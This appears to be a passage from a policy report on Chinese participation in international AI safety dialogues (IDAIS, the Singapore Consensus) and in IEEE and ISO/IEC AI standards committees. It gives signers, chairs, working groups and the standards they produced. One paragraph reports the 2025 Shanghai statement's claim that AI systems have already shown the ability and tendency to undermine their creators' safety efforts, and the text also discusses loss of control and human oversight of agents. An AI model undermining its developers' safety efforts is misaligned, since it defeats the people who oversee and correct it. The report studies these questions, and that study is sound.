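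In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the participants turned to how a developer could prove that a model was safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but for those above them the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. The signers also wanted research into ways for one state to check another's safety claims. They were vaguer about funding than in the first two statements, replacing "one third" with a "significant fraction".

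The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 33 signers of the Venice statement, 12 of them from China. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European standards committee on AI, also signed, so the group had begun to overlap with the people who write standards.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with deception. Its participants no longer treated loss of control as only a future danger, and cited AI systems that had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They called for systems that are safe by design and for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checks. The 2023 signers had already asked for AI to be kept under human control, although Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the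 2025 statement as the first global call to do so.

*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the IDAIS website, lists 32 signers of the Shanghai statement, 15 of them from Chinese organisations. Two of the signers worked at CAICT and also held posts in the AIIA, the alliance behind the 2019 pledge. Zeng, who had signed all three earlier statements, is not on the list.

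The latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is the most specific so far. The signers predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular duty to coordinate. They called for a legal compact, going beyond voluntary commitments, that would require testing and a delayed release for models with dangerous cyber capabilities. To guard against biological misuse, they recommended mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and removing dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

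This statement is also narrower than the earlier ones. Non-state attackers threaten every government, so it is easier for American and Chinese scientists to agree on them than on the two states' own cyber operations. The English version defines these attackers as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the official Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm under contract to a state could count under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The differences in the figures look like slips, but the difference in definition would matter if anyone turned the statement into an agreement.

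### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities rather than prohibitions. By its own account, a planning committee of eight, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, drafted it from existing research agendas. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the committee revised it over several rounds of comments.

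The result sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, and it leaves out policy research. Tegmark and colleagues argue that rivals can share some of this work without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. Apart from the two committee members, 13 contributors came from Chinese organisations, six of them from Tsinghua. The list also included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but none from a large Chinese AI company.

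That had changed by the second edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance, and two from CAICT. Five of its 14 steering committee members were from Chinese organisations, as was one of its three lead writers, Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group. In 2025 none of the writing coordinators worked for a Chinese organisation.

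The new edition added a fourth area, on preparing society for failures and misuse, and gave more attention to open-weight models, which Chinese companies such as Alibaba release. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), including human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. For each principle, the report describes governance in jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, which makes it more like the work of a standards committee.

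### Whom do the signers speak for?

Chinese scientists formally write and sign these documents only as individuals. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus state that contributors took part in their individual capacities. The IDAIS statements are recommendations to governments and developers, and the signers promised nothing on behalf of their employers. When Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, he endorsed limits that his company would have to respect, but did not commit it to a test, a budget or a date.

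Some signatures still carry more weight than a private opinion. Xue Lan led the committee that wrote China's most official principles, and the CAICT staff who signed in Shanghai work for an institute under a ministry. They probably would not have signed something they expected their superiors to reject. Western signers have included an OECD official and an Anthropic researcher, whose signatures did not bind their organisations either.

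The signers are also not a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers. The same few people, especially Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, signed repeatedly, and people who worry about extreme risks are more likely to attend a conference about them. Their agreement is real, but it doesn't show how widely Chinese scientists share their views.

### Have their ideas reached officials?

The signers had access to officials. After the Beijing meeting they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The organisers name no officials and record no commitment. They report a similar meeting after the Shanghai dialogue. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference adds that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, discussed AI safety privately with Chinese government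 officials. Neither account is independent, because the first comes from the organisers and Concordia AI's founder also signed the Shanghai statement.

Senior figures have since used similar language. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's conference that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control. In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection is not neutral.

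Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is a closer match. The chair warned that advances in frontier AI threaten critical infrastructure, a central concern of the London meeting that April. But many governments and companies were worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks by then, so Chinese officials could have learned of the threat without IDAIS.

Timing is a further reason for doubt, because the Ethical Norms of 2021 already required that AI always remain under human control, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. The influence may have run partly the other way, with Chinese signers bringing official language into the joint statements. It would be better evidence of IDAIS influence if Chinese regulations or standards adopted its more distinctive proposals, such as safety cases that independent experts must approve before further training.

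## How did Chinese engineers and companies enter the IEEE's work on AI?

Chinese participants entered the IEEE's work on AI through its ethics programme and its technical standards. Individual researchers joined the ethics programme after the first version of its main text had come out, and few of them seem to have led projects there. Chinese companies and universities have played a much larger part in technical standards, where they have started, chaired and largely staffed several working groups since 2018.

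### Joining the ethics programme

The IEEE launched its Global Initiative in April 2016, hoping to get past both the "paranoia" and the "uncritical admiration" it saw in discussions of autonomous systems. In December it released the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, with eight sections on subjects such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons. It asked the public for comments and received more than 200 pages, according to the IEEE's background paper.

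The second version had five new sections and over 120 issues for discussion, up from over 80. By then the programme had more than doubled in size, and some of the new members came from China. The background paper does not describe the criticism of the first version or link it to this recruitment. A new section on classical ethics treats the dominance of Western traditions as a problem and discusses what Buddhist ethics, the African tradition of Ubuntu and Japanese Shinto could contribute to the design of AI systems, so some readers had probably complained of a Western bias.

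Chinese researchers also translated *Ethically Aligned Design*. Ding wrote in March 2018 that they were doing so as part of the Global Initiative, but he did not name them. Unlike readers of the Chinese Asilomar text, these translators worked inside the programme and could send objections to the drafters while the IEEE was still revising the document. There is no record of whether they did.

### From ethics to a fail-safe test

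The eleven standards projects that grew out of the ethics programme cover subjects such as transparency, privacy, bias, children's data and human wellbeing. P7000 sets out a process for finding ethical problems at each stage of a system's design. P7009, on fail-safe design, is the closest to AI safety in the engineering sense.

Under P7009, the developer of a delivery robot first needs a fail-safe mechanism for faults such as a camera failing in a busy street. The mechanism might make the robot slow down, pull over and call for help. A tester then causes the fault on purpose and measures what the robot does. A certifier rates the result on a scale from weak to strong, so a robot that always stops safely would score higher than one that sometimes stops in the road. If the score is poor, the developer follows the standard's instructions for improvement and tests again. The IEEE wanted developers,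 regulators and users to be able to rely on the same procedure. It published the finished standard in 2024.

It is hard to tell how many Chinese engineers worked on P7009 or the other early projects, because published IEEE standards name working group members, but names alone do not show who worked for a Chinese organisation. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* (a PAR is the request that authorises a project) lists 33 current projects on ethics and the social effects of technology. Only one chair, Fan Peng, gives a contact address at a Chinese institution. His project, P3700, concerns emergency routes in disasters and has little to do with AI ethics. Many other chairs use private email addresses, so the list may understate Chinese leadership, but it contains no sign of a large Chinese role.

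### Ant Group and shared machine learning

Chinese organisations had much more control over IEEE 2830, a standard on machine learning with data from several owners. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, started and chaired the project, according to TMTPost (2022).

The standard addresses a common business problem. Two banks, for example, might want to train a fraud detector on their combined records without showing each other their customers' data. Under IEEE 2830, each bank encrypts its records and sends them to a third party. The third party uses both sets to train a model for the banks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to look into. OECD's *IEEE 2830-2021* identifies this protected environment as the method's distinctive feature. The standard specifies the parts such a system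 must have, the order in which they work, and the security requirements.

The working group held its first meeting in Beijing on 27 October 2019, under the rules for entity-based projects, in which organisations hold the votes. Yuan Qi chaired it. The members approved Cheng Hong of Alibaba as vice-chair, according to the unapproved minutes (IEEE, 2019). The minutes also list Bingzhe Wu of Peking University as secretary. People from Lenovo, Zhejiang University and the state standards institute CESI proposed or seconded motions. Four of the five motions passed by voice vote without opposition. The minutes give no result for the other, on the secretary's appointment. Two speakers from Ant gave an introduction to shared machine learning.

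Every organisation named in the minutes is Chinese, apart from the IEEE itself. The minutes do not include the roll call, so foreign members may also have attended. According to TMTPost, the IEEE SA board approved the standard unanimously in June 2021. Kepeng Li was the chair by then, according to the standard's web page (IEEE, 2021), which does not list the organisations that voted on the final draft.

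### Federated learning and model formats

Qiang Yang chaired the group that wrote IEEE 3652.1, a standard on federated learning. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together, but each trains it on its own records and shares only what the model has learned, not the records themselves. *Three New Laws of AI* (Yang, 2020) lists his positions as chief AI officer of WeBank, a Chinese online bank, and chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

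His group's document defines federated learning, sorts it into categories, matches each to suitable uses, and covers performance and regulation (IEEE, 2021). It is a guide, the weakest of the IEEE's three main types of standards document. A full standard contains requirements, a recommended practice contains recommendations, and a guide mainly describes options. A company therefore cannot fail to comply with IEEE 3652.1 as it could with IEEE 2830.

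The third example, IEEE 2941, deals with the format of AI models. A developer may train a model with one company's software and want to run it with another's, which is difficult if each stores models differently. The standard covers a common representation for models and formats for compressing, packaging and distributing them (IEEE, 2022). Later parts cover basic mathematical operations and the connections between applications and the software that runs models. Yonghong Tian of Peking University chairs the working group. Huawei and Baidu, which both make software for training models, sent people to its third meeting, according to IEEE's *Attendance List of the 3rd AIM Plenary Meeting* (2021).

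| Standard | Subject | Chair | Start | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2830-2021 | Training on pooled, encrypted data | Yuan Qi, then Kepeng Li | First meeting, October 2019 | October 2021 |
| IEEE 3652.1-2020 | Federated learning (guide) | Qiang Yang | Project approved, December 2018 | March 2021 |
| IEEE 2941-2021 | Formats for AI models | Yonghong Tian | Project approved, September 2020 | March 2022 |

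The Chinese-led 2941 group adopted IEEE's rules for individual members at its first meeting, in December 2020, as IEEE's *Meeting Minutes of the 1st AIM Working Group Plenary Meeting* record. It is therefore not entity-based, although people sometimes describe all Chinese-led IEEE work that way. The choice of rules affected who had power in the group. IEEE's *Attendance List of the 6th 2941 Plenary Meeting* (2021) names 16 voting members and three officers, who came from 11 organisations. If the officers also had votes, Peking University had five of the 19, or 26%. Under entity rules, it would have had one vote in 11, or 9%.

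### Why entity-based projects suit Chinese companies

A company that wants an international standard for its own technology has several reasons to choose an entity-based IEEE project. It needs no nomination from SAC, and it can propose the project itself, recruit partners it already works with, and hold the chair. Each member has only one vote, which also stops a large rival from dominating the group.

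The process can also be quick. The IEEE published the three standards 18 to 27 months after the starting dates in the table. ISO/IEC projects have up to 36 months just to reach the approval stage, although many finish sooner.

IEEE 2830 also has commercial value in China. TMTPost called it the world's first international standard of its kind, and in January 2022 Ant and other members of the working group promoted it at a Chinese internet industry conference. A manager at Ant said that a standard would help different companies' privacy products work together. That would benefit customers, and Ant would also benefit if competitors built their products around a design it had helped to write.

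Ant has kept using this route. AntTech's *What Does the New IEEE 3169‑2025 Standard Mean for Privacy‑Preserving Computation Security?* reports that the company led another standard, released in October 2025, on the security of privacy-preserving computation. Ant's related 2024 white paper had proposed a single system for grading the security of such products. If the standard contains that system, it would be a clear case of a Chinese company getting its own text adopted, the strongest of the four measures of participation. But the account comes from Ant, and confirming it would require comparing the two documents.

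Domestic and IEEE work can also overlap. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Model and Algorithm Working Group* describes a Chinese group that lists IEEE project P3142, on training large models across many machines, among its current work. A group that already meets to write Chinese standards can take on an IEEE draft with little extra effort.

A company that joins the IEEE as an entity member is still subject to foreign law. The AI Standards Committee's rules for entity working groups (IEEE, 2021) require all participants to obey the applicable national and international laws. In 2019, the IEEE briefly limited the role of Huawei staff because of US export rules. By December 2021, Huawei employees were voting members of the 2941 group.

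### Can a standard be international with members from one country?

Critics could object that such standards are international only in name, and the attendance records support this objection. Of the 26 people on the December 2021 list for IEEE 2941, 23 gave an affiliation. Twenty were from Chinese organisations, two were from Tencent America (the US arm of a Chinese company), and one was an IEEE observer.

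The IEEE's rules allow Chinese engineers and companies to take part in its work on AI. Unlike ISO and IEC, the IEEE does not need several countries to promise experts before a project can start. It requires a balance of interests, such as makers and users of a technology, regardless of nationality.

The IEEE defends its process as open to everyone. Once a working group finishes its draft, the IEEE holds a separate ballot, which eligible members can join without having attended the group's meetings. At least 75% of those in the ballot group must return a vote. A review committee and the IEEE SA board then check that the group followed the rules. Engineers from other countries could have joined the 2941 group or its ballots, and the Chinese members were not to blame if those engineers stayed away.

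A formally open process may still attract few outsiders. Eight days before voting closed on the first extra part of the 2941 series, only 42% of voters had returned their ballots (IEEE, 2022), although the standard passed later that year. The next part had an 85% return, 12 comments and no votes against in a ballot of 24 experts (IEEE, 2023). Unanimous approval could mean that the draft was good, or that nobody with a different interest was voting. The voters' nationalities would help to settle this, but the minutes do not give them. Meetings scheduled in Beijing time may also have discouraged people in Europe and America from taking part.

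There are some signs of foreign involvement. The University of the West of Scotland lists IEEE 2941 (IEEE, 2022) among its research outputs, so someone there probably contributed, though in what role is unclear. Intel took part in the first discussion of a newer Ant-led project, P3181, according to an account on BestHub, a Chinese technology site. Outside the IEEE, the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, listed the federated learning guide as a reference because it would help the agency consider how such systems work and how to manage them.

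The objection is therefore strong against the way IEEE 2941 was drafted, and weaker against the federated learning guide, which another international body found useful. Publication by an international body does not make a text the product of international negotiation. A company outside China can still adopt a good technical format whoever wrote it, as companies do with formats from a single American firm. Drafting by one country would be a bigger problem for a standard on acceptable risk or human oversight, which requires people to settle disagreements about values as well as engineering.

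The same test applies to Western groups. The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* was meant to represent humanity, but the IEEE brought in members from China, India and Brazil only for the second.

### Who leads the current projects, and how many concern safety?

The IEEE's AI Standards Committee, which oversees IEEE 2830 and the federated learning guide, has 73 active projects, 48 entity-based and 25 individual, according to IEEE's *Active PARs*. Many are narrow industrial projects. Eight of the entity-based ones concern electric power, and others cover poultry farming, mineral exploration and household appliances.

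Chinese organisations are well represented on the committee but do not run it. They employ 18 of the 82 people on the IEEE roster, including three at Alibaba and two each at Huawei and Lenovo. As far as the roster shows, none of the three officers named in the IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* works for a Chinese organisation. The chair, Richard Tong, is from Carnegie Learning, an American education company.

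The project list does not include chairs, so it can't show how many projects are Chinese-led. Ant says it leads P3181, which combines cryptography with trusted execution environments, and IEEE names Tingting Li as the chair. P3142 is probably Chinese-led too, since the Chinese working group counts it as its own. Tian's group has two more projects under a different IEEE committee, on formats for large pre-trained models and for graph neural networks, which process data about connections. Chinese leadership also extends to finished standards. According to IEEE, Xiaoyuan Bai, listed under Alibaba on the roster, chaired the group behind a standard for privacy-preserving computing platforms that the board approved in December 2023.

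Only seven of the 73 projects are mainly about the safety, risks or security of AI systems themselves:

| Project | Type | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3157 | Entity | Testing computer vision models for vulnerabilities | Final review |
| P3395 | Individual | Safeguards against malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI | Drafting |
| P3396 | Individual | Defining and evaluating AI risk, safety and trustworthiness | Drafting |
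| P3423 | Entity | Safety, explainability and stability of self-driving algorithms | Drafting |
| P3462 | Individual | Protecting children from abuse involving generative AI | Final review |
| P3511 | Entity | Managing the risks of generative AI | Drafting |
| P7018 | Individual | Security and trustworthiness of generative AI models | Drafting |

This count depends on how broadly safety is defined. Including three entity-based projects on privacy would bring it to ten, and several others list safety among many technical requirements. Under the narrow definition, safety is the main subject of four of the 25 individual projects (16%) but only three of the 48 entity-based ones (6%). Companies seem more willing to pay for standards that help them sell their products or connect them to other products, and this is probably true of companies from any country.

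P3395 comes closest to the concerns of the Asilomar principles and the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to IEEE, Marina Cortes chairs P3395, and Jeanine DeFalco of the University of New Haven, who is also vice-chair of the whole committee, chairs P3396. Both projects began in September 2023 and are still being drafted. Chinese organisations may lead some of the other five projects, but there is no public evidence that they lead either of these two.

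The security requirements in the Chinese-led standards mostly protect data from theft or misuse. IEEE 2830, for example, can stop one bank from reading another's records, but it does not cover whether the model trained on those records behaves safely or whether a person can shut it down. Chinese engineers have gained experience running international projects through this work. They could use that experience to propose a project on human control or dangerous capabilities, subjects on which Chinese scientists have already signed joint statements.

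## How did China gain its place in the ISO/IEC committee on AI?

China has been active in SC 42 from the start. It hosted the committee's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, where a Chinese expert took charge of the group on computational approaches to AI, one of four new groups. China still convenes that group's successor, and Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents by December 2025. The group on trustworthiness, which is closer to AI safety, has had an Irish convenor since it began.

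The main dispute concerns the chair. He is a US nominee, but he worked for the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post.

### From Vladivostok to Beijing

JTC 1, the ISO/IEC committee on information technology, decided to create an AI subcommittee, SC 42, at its October 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, Russia, and appointed Wael Diab as chair in the same resolution. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* (2017) recommended five areas of work: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness, societal concerns, and big data, which another JTC 1 group already covered.

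ISO's Technical Management Board and its counterpart at the IEC had to approve the decision, and both considered it that November. ISO administered the new committee, and Heather Benko of ANSI, the American national body, became its manager.

SC 42 first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, before the two boards had completed their approval. It formed a working group on foundational standards under Paul Cotton of Canada, and three study groups, which investigate a subject and can propose projects. Tangli Liu of China convened the study group on computational approaches, David Filip of Ireland convened the one on trustworthiness, and Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan convened the one on use cases.

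Liu's group was to examine the methods used in AI systems, such as machine learning and reasoning, and how industry applied them, according to an interview with Diab by Antoinette Price of the IEC. Filip's group received the subjects most closely related to safety, including robustness, controllability, transparency and bias. The Beijing meeting also approved SC 42's formal link with the IEEE.

### The dispute over "societal concerns"

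ISO's board had approved the new committee on condition that it leave out societal concerns, one of the five areas JTC 1 had recommended. JTC 1's history of the committee does not include the board's reasons. The most likely reason is that the phrase "societal concerns" had no clear limits. The delegates in Beijing conceded in their reply that the phrase was very broad and could cover matters both inside and outside JTC 1's remit. A committee of information technology experts might, for instance, have ended up writing about employment policy.

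The delegates sent the board a document explaining what they meant and asked it to lift the exclusion. The board agreed in 2018. The IEC did not need to change its approval, which had included societal concerns from the start, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The two boards completed the approval of SC 42 that May.

JTC 1 had recommended the subject six months before the Beijing meeting, and the published summary of the resolution does not name the country that proposed it, so the meeting's location is not enough reason to credit China with this change. In October 2018 SC 42 assigned societal concerns to its groups on trustworthiness and use cases. In April 2019 it approved a report on ethical and societal concerns, with Mikael Hjalmarson of Sweden as editor.

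### Did the chair go "China's way"?

SC 42's officer lists show ANSI as Diab's national body. When Price interviewed him after the Beijing meeting, he was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He was still chair in September 2026, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) listed him as a vice president responsible for AI standards at Futurewei, Huawei's research subsidiary in the United States.

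Ding wrote in March 2018 that the chair and the first meeting were "hotly contested affairs that ultimately went China's way". He treated this as an important sign of China's ambition to shape AI standards. His evidence was a conversation with one unnamed person who knew about the committee's discussions. He did not say who else wanted the chair, which other cities offered to host, or which countries were on each side.

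His claim about the venue is easy to accept, since the meeting did take place in Beijing. Hosting brings publicity, makes it cheap for local experts to attend, and can help a country promote its own proposals. Singapore, for example, announced a proposed standard for testing generative AI on the day it opened the April 2026 plenary, Indiplomacy reported. But China's advantage was brief. SC 42 held its next three meetings in California, Dublin and Tokyo, and by April 2026 it had met 17 times without returning to China.

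The claim about the chair depends on whether his employer matters more than his national body. Formally, the post went to the United States. Foreign companies often take part in national standards work, including in China, where the German company Siemens helped write two national standards on large AI models. Still, Huawei had a direct commercial interest in AI standards, and one of its senior employees now chaired the committee that would write them. The same concern would arise with a chair from Google or Siemens.

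As chair, Diab judges consensus but has no vote. He cannot approve a project, appoint an editor or pass a draft on his own, because the members decide all of these. He does have some say in how SC 42 plans its work. According to the business plan, in 2025 he designed the template that its groups use for annual planning. At the October 2024 plenary, he sat on the seven-person committee that drafted the resolutions.

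Chinese experts did not gain the many posts one might expect if Diab had favoured China. China received one of the four groups in 2018 and held one of the 15 convenor posts on the September 2025 officer list, while Ireland held three. The posts alone cannot rule out favouritism, because a chair could also help a country in ways that leave no record, such as cutting a discussion short. Ding could not have given an example of favouritism because he wrote before Diab had chaired a meeting.

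Diab's appointment was therefore a gain for Huawei, but there is no public evidence that it gave the Chinese government control over the committee. In May 2026 ISO/IEC JTC 1 chose chairs for two of its other subcommittees, with terms starting in 2027. If it keeps to the same timetable for SC 42, it will choose the next chair in 2027, when Diab's term ends, and that choice could be contested too.

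### The posts that Chinese experts hold

Liu's study group became Working Group 5 (WG 5) in April 2019, with Liu as convenor and Ning Sun, also of China, as secretary. The committee confirmed a new convenor in April 2022, and Sun is now convenor. Another Chinese expert, Qun Zhang, was for a time secretary of the working group on use cases.

The most recent full officer list, in the September 2025 business plan, gives these convenors for the five main working groups:

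| Working group | Earlier convenor | Convenor in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1, foundational standards | Paul Cotton, Canada | Marta Janczarski, Ireland |
| WG 2, data | Wo Chang, United States | David Boyd, United States |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | None | David Filip, Ireland |
| WG 4, use cases and applications | Fumihiro Maruyama, Japan | Nobuhiro Hosokawa, Japan |
| WG 5, computational approaches | Tangli Liu, China | Ning Sun, China |

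Countries tend to keep these posts, and only the leadership of the foundations group had passed to another country. SC 42 also runs six joint groups with other committees, on subjects such as testing, health and functional safety, and none of their ten convenors was Chinese.

China may since have gained WG 2, the data group. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (December 2025) states that Chinese experts convene both WG 2 and WG 5, but does not name the WG 2 convenor. SC 42 held a plenary in Australia from 20 to 24 October 2025 (Standards Australia, 2025) and could have replaced Boyd there, so the two documents need not conflict. But SESEC was summarising a presentation by CESI, the institute that runs China's mirror committee, so the change needs confirmation from a newer SC 42 list. If it is correct, China convenes two of the five main working groups, more than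 ever before.

Chinese experts have also served as project editors. The first was Wanzhong Ma, whom SC 42 confirmed in April 2019 as editor of the technical report on computational approaches, published in 2021. By December 2025, SESEC counted six published documents that Chinese experts had led and five more in development. Two of the six are full international standards, two are technical specifications, and two are technical reports, which contain no requirements.

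China led about 15% of the 40 documents that SC 42 had published by September 2025 and about 8% of the 61 it was then working on. Most of the Chinese-led documents deal with data, computing and the performance of machine learning, but one covers the controllability of AI systems and another, still in development, covers the risks of generative AI.

In October 2024 the committee renewed 27 editorships. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, and China had two, as did the United States, Canada and India.

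### How other countries received Chinese proposals

Some early Chinese proposals seem to have failed. At its October 2018 plenary, SC 42 considered two proposals from China on interfaces for big data and one from India on managing data analysis. The Indian proposal became a project within a year, but JTC 1's plenary highlights, which run to April 2023, list no new project on big data interfaces.

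The October 2024 plenary in Versailles is more revealing, because its resolutions list the countries that objected. SC 42 considered six requests to start a ballot on a new project:

| Proposed subject | Proposed editor's country | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Removing identities from training data | India | United States | 1 |
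| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 3 |
| Documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | 2 |
| Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 |
| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |

The United States and the United Kingdom each objected to four of the six requests, and an Indian proposal met more opposition than the Chinese one, so the first row alone does not show a Western attempt to block China. The Chinese proposal did have the most abstentions, including those of France, South Korea and Australia. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 resolutions do not record members' reasons, so it is unclear whether those who abstained doubted the text, the need for it or the country proposing it.

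All six requests passed. The Chinese project, with Wanzhong Ma as the proposed editor, was in development by December 2025, so it must also have passed the ballot that followed.

### How the mirror committee prepares China's positions

China's mirror committee, SAC/TC28/SC42, first met on 6 August 2020. By then, Chinese experts had taken part in SC 42 for more than two years. According to Wu, the new committee began with a general working group and four research groups, on models and algorithms, chips and systems, products and services, and trustworthiness.

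By July 2025, China's AI standards subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, had 27 working groups, 62 expert members and 602 member companies, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It formed 12 of the groups in 2024, ten of them for particular industrial uses of AI. SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* reports that the National AI Standardization General Group plans the whole system of AI standards and decides which committee handles which subject.

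CESI's group on basic standards handles the exchange with SC 42, but specialist groups do much of the technical work. The chips group, for example, lists the international report on machine learning hardware among its publications. The trustworthiness group is responsible for completing the China-led international specification on the risks of generative AI.

The same people can work on a Chinese text and an international one at once. In December 2025, experts from Alibaba Cloud who were also contributing to the international specification proposed a Chinese national standard on generative AI risks, and they used the specification's framework for their draft. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard first. Ideas can move between the two texts in both directions, and it may be hard to tell later which influenced the other.

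In July 2025 the mirror committee had 106 experts registered in the international SC 42, including 23 it had recruited in 2024. SC 42 reported more than 800 experts, so about one in eight was Chinese. China has only one vote among the 49 participating members, but a large delegation can cover more meetings and prepare more comments in the working groups. Registration does not show how many of the 106 are active.

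China has a second mirror committee for data standards. TC609, which the National Data Administration set up, mirrors SC 42's data group, according to SESEC. Two committees linked to different state agencies therefore help prepare China's positions on data, and they may not always agree.

The mirror committee set out its international aims in July 2025. It wanted to adopt international standards faster, turn more Chinese standards into international ones and submit more proposals to SC 42. It also wanted to take leading roles in standards on AI governance, trustworthiness and data, and to get its benchmarks, including those for evaluating AGI, adopted internationally.

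If China does convene WG 2, it may already have achieved the aim on data. The aim on trustworthiness will take longer, because SC 42 appointed Filip to convene the trustworthiness group until the end of 2027. It also appointed Janczarski to convene the foundations group for the same period. Until then, China's most practical way to gain influence over trustworthiness or foundations is to propose projects and supply editors.

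International work is a small part of what the mirror committee does. Together with the General Group, it had identified 280 standards for China's national AI system by July 2025 and 344 by December. By comparison, Chinese experts had led or were leading 11 documents in SC 42. The new priorities in December were grading the intelligence of consumer devices and measuring how well companies use AI, both of which mainly serve Chinese industry.

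The parent committee, TC28, held its standards week from 29 May to 9 June 2026, and more than 2,000 experts attended, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026*. The mirror committee's session drew over 100 participants and dealt with AI agents, especially how agents from different organisations can connect. An industry ministry official at the session called for aligning with international standards and promoting Chinese ones abroad.

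### The Chengdu plenary

China hosted a plenary meeting of JTC 1 itself in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that 29 of the more than 100 delegates were in the Chinese delegation, led by Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI. Hosting probably explains part of the delegation's size. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* lists 27 participating members. Each member has one vote, so the larger delegation did not give China more votes.

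SESEC's summary, which relies on a Chinese source, lists eight achievements by the delegation, none of which concerned SC 42. JTC 1 set up a temporary group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain) with Pan Gang of China as convenor. It decided to publish two technology reports that Chinese experts had led. It also approved the revision of a Chinese-led standard on smart cities, and Chinese experts kept their posts as convenors of the groups on smart cities and uncrewed aircraft.

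JTC 1's own record confirms several of these decisions but describes their implications more cautiously. In the Chinese account, a planned workshop on uncrewed systems will help establish a permanent structure for that work. JTC 1 describes the workshop as a chance to share an initial analysis and ask for feedback before planning anything further.

These gains were part of a broader expansion in JTC 1, where China led 69 standards between 2021 and mid-2025, up from 32 between 2016 and 2020, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025). The figures come from the Chinese side and cover fields from cloud computing to video coding. China's progress in SC 42 is therefore probably due as much to its general investment in information technology standards as to a special effort on AI.

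The Chengdu meeting also tested how far chairing a subcommittee protects a country's interests. Yu Yuntao of China chairs SC 43, JTC 1's subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned its scope, and Yu had to answer them. JTC 1 then asked SC 43 to report in May 2026 on its progress towards a revised scope.

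## What safety rules has the ISO/IEC work produced, and are they used in China?

SC 42 has published documents on how an organisation should manage AI, assess its risks, use it in safety equipment and keep it under outside control. None limits what a model may be capable of doing. By July 2025 China had adopted the management standard, but its AI developers are held mostly to standards written by Chinese committees.

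### The four main safety documents

| Document | Type | Subject | Contains requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standard | How an organisation manages its AI | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | International standard | How to assess and reduce AI risks | No, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | AI and safety equipment | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification | Whether an outsider can take control of an AI system | Yes |

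ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations, not models. To be certified, a company has to set an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards, and correct the ones that don't work. An outside auditor checks that it has done this. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), a set of slides, describes 42001 as building on ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for information security management.

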